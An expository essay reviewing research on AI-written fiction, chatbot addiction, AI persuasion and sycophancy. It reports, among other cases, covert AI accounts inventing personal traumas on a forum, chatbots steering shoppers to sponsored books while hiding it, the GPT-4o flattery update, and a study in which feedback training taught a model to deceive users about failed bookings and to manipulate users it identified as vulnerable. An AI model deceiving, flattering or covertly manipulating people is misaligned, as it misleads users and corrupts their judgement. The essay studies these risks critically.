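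People other than the reader can lose something too. In April 2025 a fan-fiction writer complained on Reddit that a devoted reader had been pasting each new chapter into ChatGPT to generate a version of the next one, instead of waiting two weeks for the real one. The reader still read the real chapters and presumably enjoyed the extra ones, but the writer, who had fitted the story around graduate school and an internship, felt violated. If enough readers did this, some writers might stop posting, and then even readers who never used AI would have less to read. Jerrentrup and Villalba similarly worry that if everyone reads stories made only for them, society will have fewer shared stories to talk about.

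### Role-play and reports of addiction

Some people say that their private fantasies have got out of hand. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who said they were addicted to AI chatbots or feared they might be. The researchers, most of them at the University of British Columbia, found three patterns:

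- Role-play and fantasy worlds, in 125 entries.
- Emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, in 86.
- Compulsive question-asking, in 13.

The other 110 entries were not assigned a type. Shen and colleagues trace all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" effect, in which users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort.

Eighty-three of the role-play entries mentioned symptoms. The writer was preoccupied with the chatbot in 55 of these, it interfered with other parts of life in 28, and the writer had tried and failed to cut down in 19. One person spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters, and neglected their schoolwork. Some said they had previously struggled with maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life) and that chatbots had made it worse.

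Across all the patterns, about half of the people who tried simply to stop said it worked. Taking up a hobby or a similar activity without AI, such as writing stories, drawing or role-playing with other people, helped in 18 of 19 entries. The problem for these people may have been the endless supply of fantasy on demand more than their taste for it. However, people who quit successfully may be more likely to post about it than people who failed.

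The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", picked those in each forum that best matched the topic, and kept only the ones in which people described a problem of their own. This is a reasonable way to study something uncommon, but a sample chosen because people reported a problem can't show how common the problem is. More than half of the classified entries involved role-play, which doesn't mean that half of role-players are addicted, or even that role-play is riskier than companionship. Role-play may be more popular, or its users may spend more time on Reddit. Character.AI alone has more than 20 million monthly users, so the 125 role-play entries could reflect a problem that affects very few people or a great many.

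Posts like these are good evidence that some people feel their use is out of control, unless most of them are exaggerating or lying, and they give researchers specific questions to ask in surveys. They don't show that chatbots caused the trouble, because someone who is lonely or already daydreams too much might have lost the same hours to games. Adding more posts doesn't solve this. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports on another analysis, of 318 posts by teenagers, which found all six standard signs of behavioural addiction. One of these was tolerance, needing more and more use to get the same effect, which isn't among the symptoms that Shen and colleagues counted. But this evidence also came from people who had chosen to write about their chatbot use.

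### The dispute over the word "addiction"

A review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo is more cautious. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that the reviewers checked 12 studies of social robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions and concluded that the studies did not establish either attachment or addiction. Being fond of a chatbot is not enough to count as attachment. The person must also want to stay close to it, turn to it in distress, draw confidence from it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Addiction requires a loss of control, with use crowding out other priorities or continuing despite real harm.

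Researchers often conflate the two ideas. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, describes one paper that defines AI addiction partly as an excessive attachment to AI systems. Impram and Szabo's review also includes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. These figures are consistent with the app relieving their loneliness, prolonging it or making no difference.

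The review's failure to find proof of addiction doesn't show that nobody is addicted. The review does not claim to be exhaustive, it covers work only up to 2025, and two of its 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The records of the original search were lost, so the reviewers had to reconstruct which sources they had used. Its conclusion is compatible with what the Reddit users described, because people can have a serious problem with a habit without meeting the criteria for a disorder. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, the closest official diagnosis, normally requires the pattern to last twelve months. A clinician would establish that by interviewing the person, and a Reddit post rarely contains enough information to tell. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the university's account of the Reddit study, also says that AI addiction is not yet a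 clinical diagnosis, although it quotes the senior researcher, Dongwook Yoon, complaining that some researchers deny the issue is real.

Usage figures can't establish whether AI fiction does people good either. People who use chatbots a similar amount can be enjoying them casually or relying on them to manage their emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. The same is probably true of stories.

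## Does liking a persuasive AI, or being convinced by it, show that it helped?

Persuasion is harder to judge than fiction because, when it works, it changes the beliefs people use to judge it, whereas someone who finishes a story still has much the same tastes as before. Suppose an AI-written essay convinces a reader that building new homes never affects rents. If a researcher then asks whether the essay was fair, the reader will compare it with a conclusion that now seems obvious, and probably won't notice what evidence it left out. A more persuasive essay will therefore tend to get better ratings, even if its claim is false.

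Whether the essay benefited the reader depends on at least four other things:

- Truth: whether the reader's new belief is more accurate than the old one.
- Reasons: whether the essay's claims are accurate, support its conclusion and leave out nothing important.
- Awareness: whether the reader knows that someone is trying to influence them.
- Reflective endorsement: whether the reader would approve of the change of mind after informed, unhurried thought.

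An essay can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Invented statistics can lead someone to a true belief, and a chatbot can disclose that it is campaigning and still mislead people. Readers seem able to report whether they endorse their new belief on reflection, but converts usually approve of their own conversion, much as people with adaptive preferences approve of whatever they have settled for. Their approval is better evidence if they give it after learning what the persuader got wrong, left out or hid, but few experiments have asked people at that point.

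### When enjoying a story lowers resistance

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". *Empowering Stories* traces the term to a metaphor in which the reader travels to another world that occupies their attention, feelings and mental images. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed a questionnaire to measure this state and proposed that stories persuade by producing it.

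Someone who reads in an editorial that drug companies are corrupt can look for counterexamples. A thriller in which a drug company ruins an honest doctor never states the claim, so there is less to argue with, and the reader is busy following the plot. According to *Web-Based Behavioral Intervention Utilizing Narrative Persuasion for HIV Prevention*, stories meet less resistance than arguments because they offer less to dispute and leave people less able and less willing to scrutinise the message. The researchers Slater and Rouner went further, according to *Does the Story Matter?* (2025), and argued that people cannot be transported into a story and counter-argue at the same time.

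If this is right, enjoying a story can be part of how it persuades. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study in which people wrote personalised stories about policy risks with an AI's help, used a short, four-statement version of the transportation questionnaire. One statement was "I wanted to learn how the narrative progressed". An app that counts how many readers open the next chapter measures something very similar. So when a political story keeps its readers engaged, they may have stopped arguing with it, and their engagement doesn't show that they accepted the message for good reasons.

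Absorbing stories don't always persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found that conspiracy fiction did not make its audience more inclined to believe in conspiracies. By contrast, *ARGUS* (2026) analysed 963,253 comments from online discussions in which people could award a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind. Comments that told a story had about 86% higher odds of earning one, after allowing for length and differences between authors. Part of the reason may be that people with a story to tell have direct experience of the subject, which is a sensible reason to listen to them.

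A language model can invent personal experiences it never had. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on an online forum over four months. The accounts claimed professional authority, personal trauma, or membership in racial, religious or political groups, and tailored replies to what they could infer about each user. The forum's members learned of this only after the experiment had ended, and they objected to the secrecy, the false identities and the profiling. Anyone who was persuaded by an invented trauma had relied on false evidence, even if they appreciated the comment.

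Reactions to AI-written stories are sometimes milder. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) tested AI-written stories based on people's opinions, their experiences, or both, and found effects on some measures of how readers regarded others. When the researchers revealed that a model had written the stories, reactions varied widely, and several people were upset. Depending on the type of story, 33% to 48% of those who read an AI-written one had already suspected AI. But so had 28% of those who read a story that wasn't AI-generated, so readers' suspicions were an unreliable guide to whether AI had written a story.

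### What makes a chatbot convincing

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used open argument rather than stories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations were engaging by the usual standards of a chat app, since participants needed only two turns to be paid but averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

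Conversations with a model were also more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The researchers then varied the models and their instructions, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training, with the same later training | +1.8 | Larger models were more accurate |
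| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on belief | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasive effect resembles Chai's method for lengthening conversations. The model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one it scored as most likely to change the person's mind. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Personalisation, which people often fear most, added only 0.4 points.

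The successful changes mostly worked by getting the model to make more factual claims. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Most claims were accurate (81% overall), but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The researchers estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

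The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became even less accurate but no more persuasive. Still, a developer who optimised only for persuasion would have made the model less truthful.

### Rating the winner

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with motivated human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could earn prizes of up to £1,000 and had paid time to research issues they had chosen themselves. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers in a separate comparison. It won over 48% of the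 people who had opposed its position, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

In the final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7p. People rated the AI as more enjoyable and more empathetic than the canvassers, and said it made stronger arguments and taught them more. They also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these scores may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". The housing essay has the same problem, since the people judging the persuader had just been won over.

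Another of the experiments helps to show that making many claims quickly made the AI more persuasive and somewhat more enjoyable. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people found the AI more human.

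People could not tell whether those claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so a high score for "I learned a lot" can't be used to tell whether a persuader informed people or misled them.

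None of this means that the participants were worse off. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed depends on what it replaces, and a lot of ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. The donations may also have benefited the children the charity helps rather than the donors.

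### Why satisfied customers didn't notice the steering

Shopping makes it easier to see when a persuader is serving someone else. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to whether a book would suit the reader. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

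After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. They could keep the book or take a dollar, and they chose again after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
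| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 (may be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

Nobody could have detected the steering from satisfaction ratings, because all four chatbot groups were more satisfied than the search group, including the one whose chatbot described every book neutrally. The ratings therefore mainly showed that people liked shopping by conversation. The chatbot groups were no more confident than the search group that their book suited them, and no more likely to say they would read it.

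It was also hard for customers to see how the chatbots persuaded them. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. Even after judging the book they chose and the conversation they had, customers can't easily judge the book they would have chosen if the chatbot had described it with equal enthusiasm.

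Before the disclosure, 30% to 39% of people in each group kept their book rather than take the dollar, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. That may be so, but the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so a randomly promoted title may have been about as good as anything the reader would have found alone. If so, the steering did them little harm. The same methods could do real harm with loans or medical treatments, where a sponsor's product may be much worse than the alternatives, and customers might be just as satisfied at first.

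The second decision is close to a test of whether people endorsed their choice on reflection, because they made it knowing which books the system had promoted. The share who wanted their book fell by five percentage points from roughly a third, so about one in seven of those who had wanted it changed their minds. But the disclosure presented the study as one about AI manipulation, so some people may have been rejecting the manipulation rather than the book.

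### Conversations that weakened false beliefs

The same sort of persuasion can also benefit people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people explain to GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed. Over three rounds, the model answered with evidence tailored to each person's reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The main analyses included 2,044 believers. Costello and colleagues report that the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched views, and that the effect was still present two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not discussed also fell.

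These conversations mostly gave people true claims and good reasons. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the researchers asked a professional fact-checker to assess claims from the conversations, and the fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false. The persuasive effect also lasted two months, which is a modest sign that people endorsed the change, since they had time to reconsider and to hear the other side again.

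Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, called the study an important step forward but doubted that it had dealt with the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories, which Sutton compares to junk food that leaves people hungry. Most participants did still believe their theory afterwards, but someone who becomes less sure of a false theory is closer to the truth. Participants' belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, when it should have risen if unmet needs were simply pushing people towards them.

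In 2026 *Science* published a warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Phelan explains that the researchers had not applied their rules for screening participants as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026 and say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

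Later experiments make it unlikely that those errors produced the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect also appeared when participants thought they were talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine.

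The approach can also work on conspiracy theories about very recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that conversations with a chatbot countered such theories as they emerged. The chatbot acknowledged when there was too little information to reach a conclusion, and encouraged people to check credible sources. Optimising an AI only to win the argument would do little to encourage either behaviour.

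### The same conversation with the opposite aim

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of conversation favours the truth. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and people rated their belief from 0 to 100.

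| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when the AI promoted the theory | Change when it debunked the theory | False claims (promoting / debunking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, though debunking produced more very large changes of mind. People preferred the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them new things, compared with 5.14. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose more. The second experiment gave similar ratings. A developer who chose between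 the two versions by users' ratings in an A/B test would have released the one that promoted conspiracy theories.

Costello and colleagues offer two explanations. First, surprising claims may feel more informative. Second, participants had picked theories they already half believed, so the debunking AI had to contradict them while the other AI could agree. People prefer to be agreed with, which also rewards sycophancy.

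Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting the theories and hardly affected debunking. It got worse at promoting them partly because in about 15% of conversations it never made the case it had been told to make, and often argued against the theory once it started setting out the facts. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory in each experiment, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, because a model can mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. So checking each of an AI's claims for accuracy is not enough to show that it gave someone good reasons.

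Newer models differed widely in the fourth experiment. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in it by 16 points or more, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it and lowered belief by 14 points.

The experiments also tested whether the new beliefs would last after people received better information. People who had talked to the promoting AI were told that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, the debunking AI's effect remained after its false claims were corrected. So belief changes that looked similar immediately after the first conversation differed after correction. The test isn't neutral, since the correcting AI was also persuasive and pushed belief below its original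 level, but it distinguished the two cases where ratings had been misleading.

Another useful check may be whether people are willing to express a belief in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, they each raised private belief by more than 20 points but raised that proportion by only about 9, an increase that could be due to chance. Evidently, some people came to believe a theory more without becoming willing to post in favour of it.

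### Warnings and forgetting

If people can't detect false claims or steering, telling them what the AI is trying to do might help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy positions on which AI had earlier been especially persuasive. Before chatting, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions, which made the chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning gave some protection. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had no significant effect, perhaps because they marked the product without explaining how the chatbot was arguing for it.

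It is less clear when such a warning should appear, because models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated conversations in which users wanted information or advice, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies. Among popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit, 63% contained at least one. The count includes encouragement and logical arguments, such as a good explanation of why someone should see a doctor, so it doesn't show that the models were manipulating anyone.

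Most of these effects fade with time. In the 2025 political experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Briefly believing a falsehood may do someone little harm, unless they vote, buy something or refuse treatment before the belief fades.

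The effects may also be smaller in everyday use, where nobody pays people to discuss a set topic. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the political conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Many people may seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, but others may do so often. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects.

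## What happens when a model is trained on what users approve of?

Most of the persuasive chatbots in those experiments had instructions to change people's minds. A developer can also unintentionally create a chatbot that misleads people, just by training it on the answers users liked. The best-documented example is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

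### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher information, and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the longer of its two accounts of what went wrong, OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

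OpenAI's usual measurements did not reveal the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The only warning in OpenAI's account came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch. They said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and released the update.

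The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

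OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

In its longer account, OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a more specific warning than it has admitted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the late-March version the company went back to was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

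The people in the A/B test had liked the update, but complaints began as soon as everyone had it. One user mocked the model by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and got the reply that it had potential. A single compliment can seem kind, so someone rating one answer has little reason to mark it down. The same is true of someone rating a single "galactic" story. The flattery may have become irritating only with repetition.

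But the complaints about flattery came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less, other users protested that the new model was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. The flattery episode shows that a model can do well on ratings and return visits while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful, but it doesn't show that people dislike flattery.

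The harm may have been serious for some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much sycophancy contributed.

### How approval turns into flattery

Training can make a model more sycophantic even if users don't prefer flattery on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that uses a reward model, increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and that most of these score badly because they are empty. If flattering answers still make up 40% of the top-scoring tenth,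 training the model towards its best-scoring answers will make it flatter people more. This is the same selection effect as in the example of the thousand stories, with flattery as the extra appeal.

Human feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one early study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but Nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticised R1's stories, could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. If some models do learn flattery from their training text, removing the thumbs-up signal would reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it.

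Six months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on users' approval could in principle produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They started with a small model that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other models to play its users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations they trained the model on the replies with especially good and especially bad ratings, and then began again. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four of their settings:

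- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, which users couldn't see, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever views the questions implied, however extreme.

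In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify these users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earns more approval than encouraging everyone, because the other 98% would have rated the model lower. It is also hard to detect, because a developer who read 100 random conversations would expect only two to involve a susceptible user, and the average rating would look excellent.

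The susceptible users were unrealistically easy to spot. Another model had been told to write a background note for each of them implying that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people usually give weaker clues, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may gather many of them. Williams and colleagues also admit that the setting with hesitant users was unrealistic. Their results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely this is in a commercial product.

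The results of attempts to prevent the manipulation are more worrying than the manipulation itself. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes left the trained model with subtler forms of manipulation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often did no worse than before training.

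The GPT-4o update has since shown that adding user feedback to a real product's training can contribute to sycophancy. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people, but OpenAI also doesn't say that it checked for this.

Some developers now handle raw user feedback more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a commercial product closely related to interactive fiction. Meta's researchers trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or send a heart, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. Their main reward came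 from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies.

Trained annotators are less likely than users to reward a reply out of politeness or loneliness. But Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, so using annotators improved the measurement while the goal remained engagement. Seven of the eight models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on its measure of depth. Nie and colleagues say that conversations on the platform centre on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. The measures of progress they list are engagement, safety and how well a character follows its description, none of which would show whether users' wellbeing had improved.

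### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People often ask chatbots about their disagreements with others, and a flattering answer can affect the other person too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, other members had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

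They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged the narrator wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. The table shows the effect of a supportive reply relative to a critical one, on seven-point scales.

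| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, AI reply | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. Their willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the real ones. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

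Participants often described the supportive AI as objective, fair or honest, although it had just taken their side. In the experiment with labels, supportive replies had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective. High fairness ratings can therefore be associated with a larger effect on people's judgement, much as feeling that they had learned a lot was associated with inaccurate claims in the persuasion experiments.

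Whether being less willing to apologise is a harm depends on who was wrong. The imagined quarrels at least had Reddit's verdict, but the real ones had none, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately looked for ambiguous disputes. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and a person who apologises for everything might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. But the supportive AI would have told them so in any case, so its support gave them no information about the quarrel, even when it was deserved.

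### Would a friend have said the same?

In the mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, who worked on some of the political persuasion experiments, objects to the conclusion that sycophantic AI harms people. Tappin notes that the critical chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The human advisers in the 49% comparison were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, but most people would discuss a quarrel with a partner, relative or friend, who might flatter them as much as the AI or more. Tappin doesn't claim that they do, and accepts that the study is a good test of more sycophantic AI against less sycophantic AI, but argues that it can't show whether people are worse off for having asked a chatbot.

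One of Cheng and colleagues' own results strengthens the objection. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more, but it changed their judgement of the quarrel by about the same amount as it did for other participants. Flattery may therefore do as much damage per conversation when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine, in which case the comparison depends on how often each of them flatters.

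Tappin is probably also right that the critical chatbot exaggerated the effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In their experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral AI. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, and the neutral AI may have come across as supportive. But the result suggests part of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' study arose because criticism made people more contrite, rather than because support made them less so.

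It is harder to establish whether friends flatter as much as chatbots do. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted much more understanding and recognition of their strengths from someone close to them than from an AI. This fits Tappin's suspicion, since people who go to their friends for reassurance presumably get some. In another experiment, however, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a chosen confidant understand them if they had just talked to a sycophantic AI rather than a neutral one (0.18 standard deviations).

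The researchers also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic or neutral AI every other day or had no AI. People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. They spent just as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version.

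The trial is some evidence against the strongest version of Tappin's objection, because if friends were already as affirming as the sycophantic AI, we wouldn't expect them to seem less satisfying after people had used it for a few weeks. The evidence isn't conclusive, since friends may flatter as readily as a chatbot but also be busy, interrupt, or want to talk about their own problems. The difference in satisfaction was also small, and Kirk and colleagues, who varied an AI's warmth rather than its agreement, found no difference in emotional health after a month.

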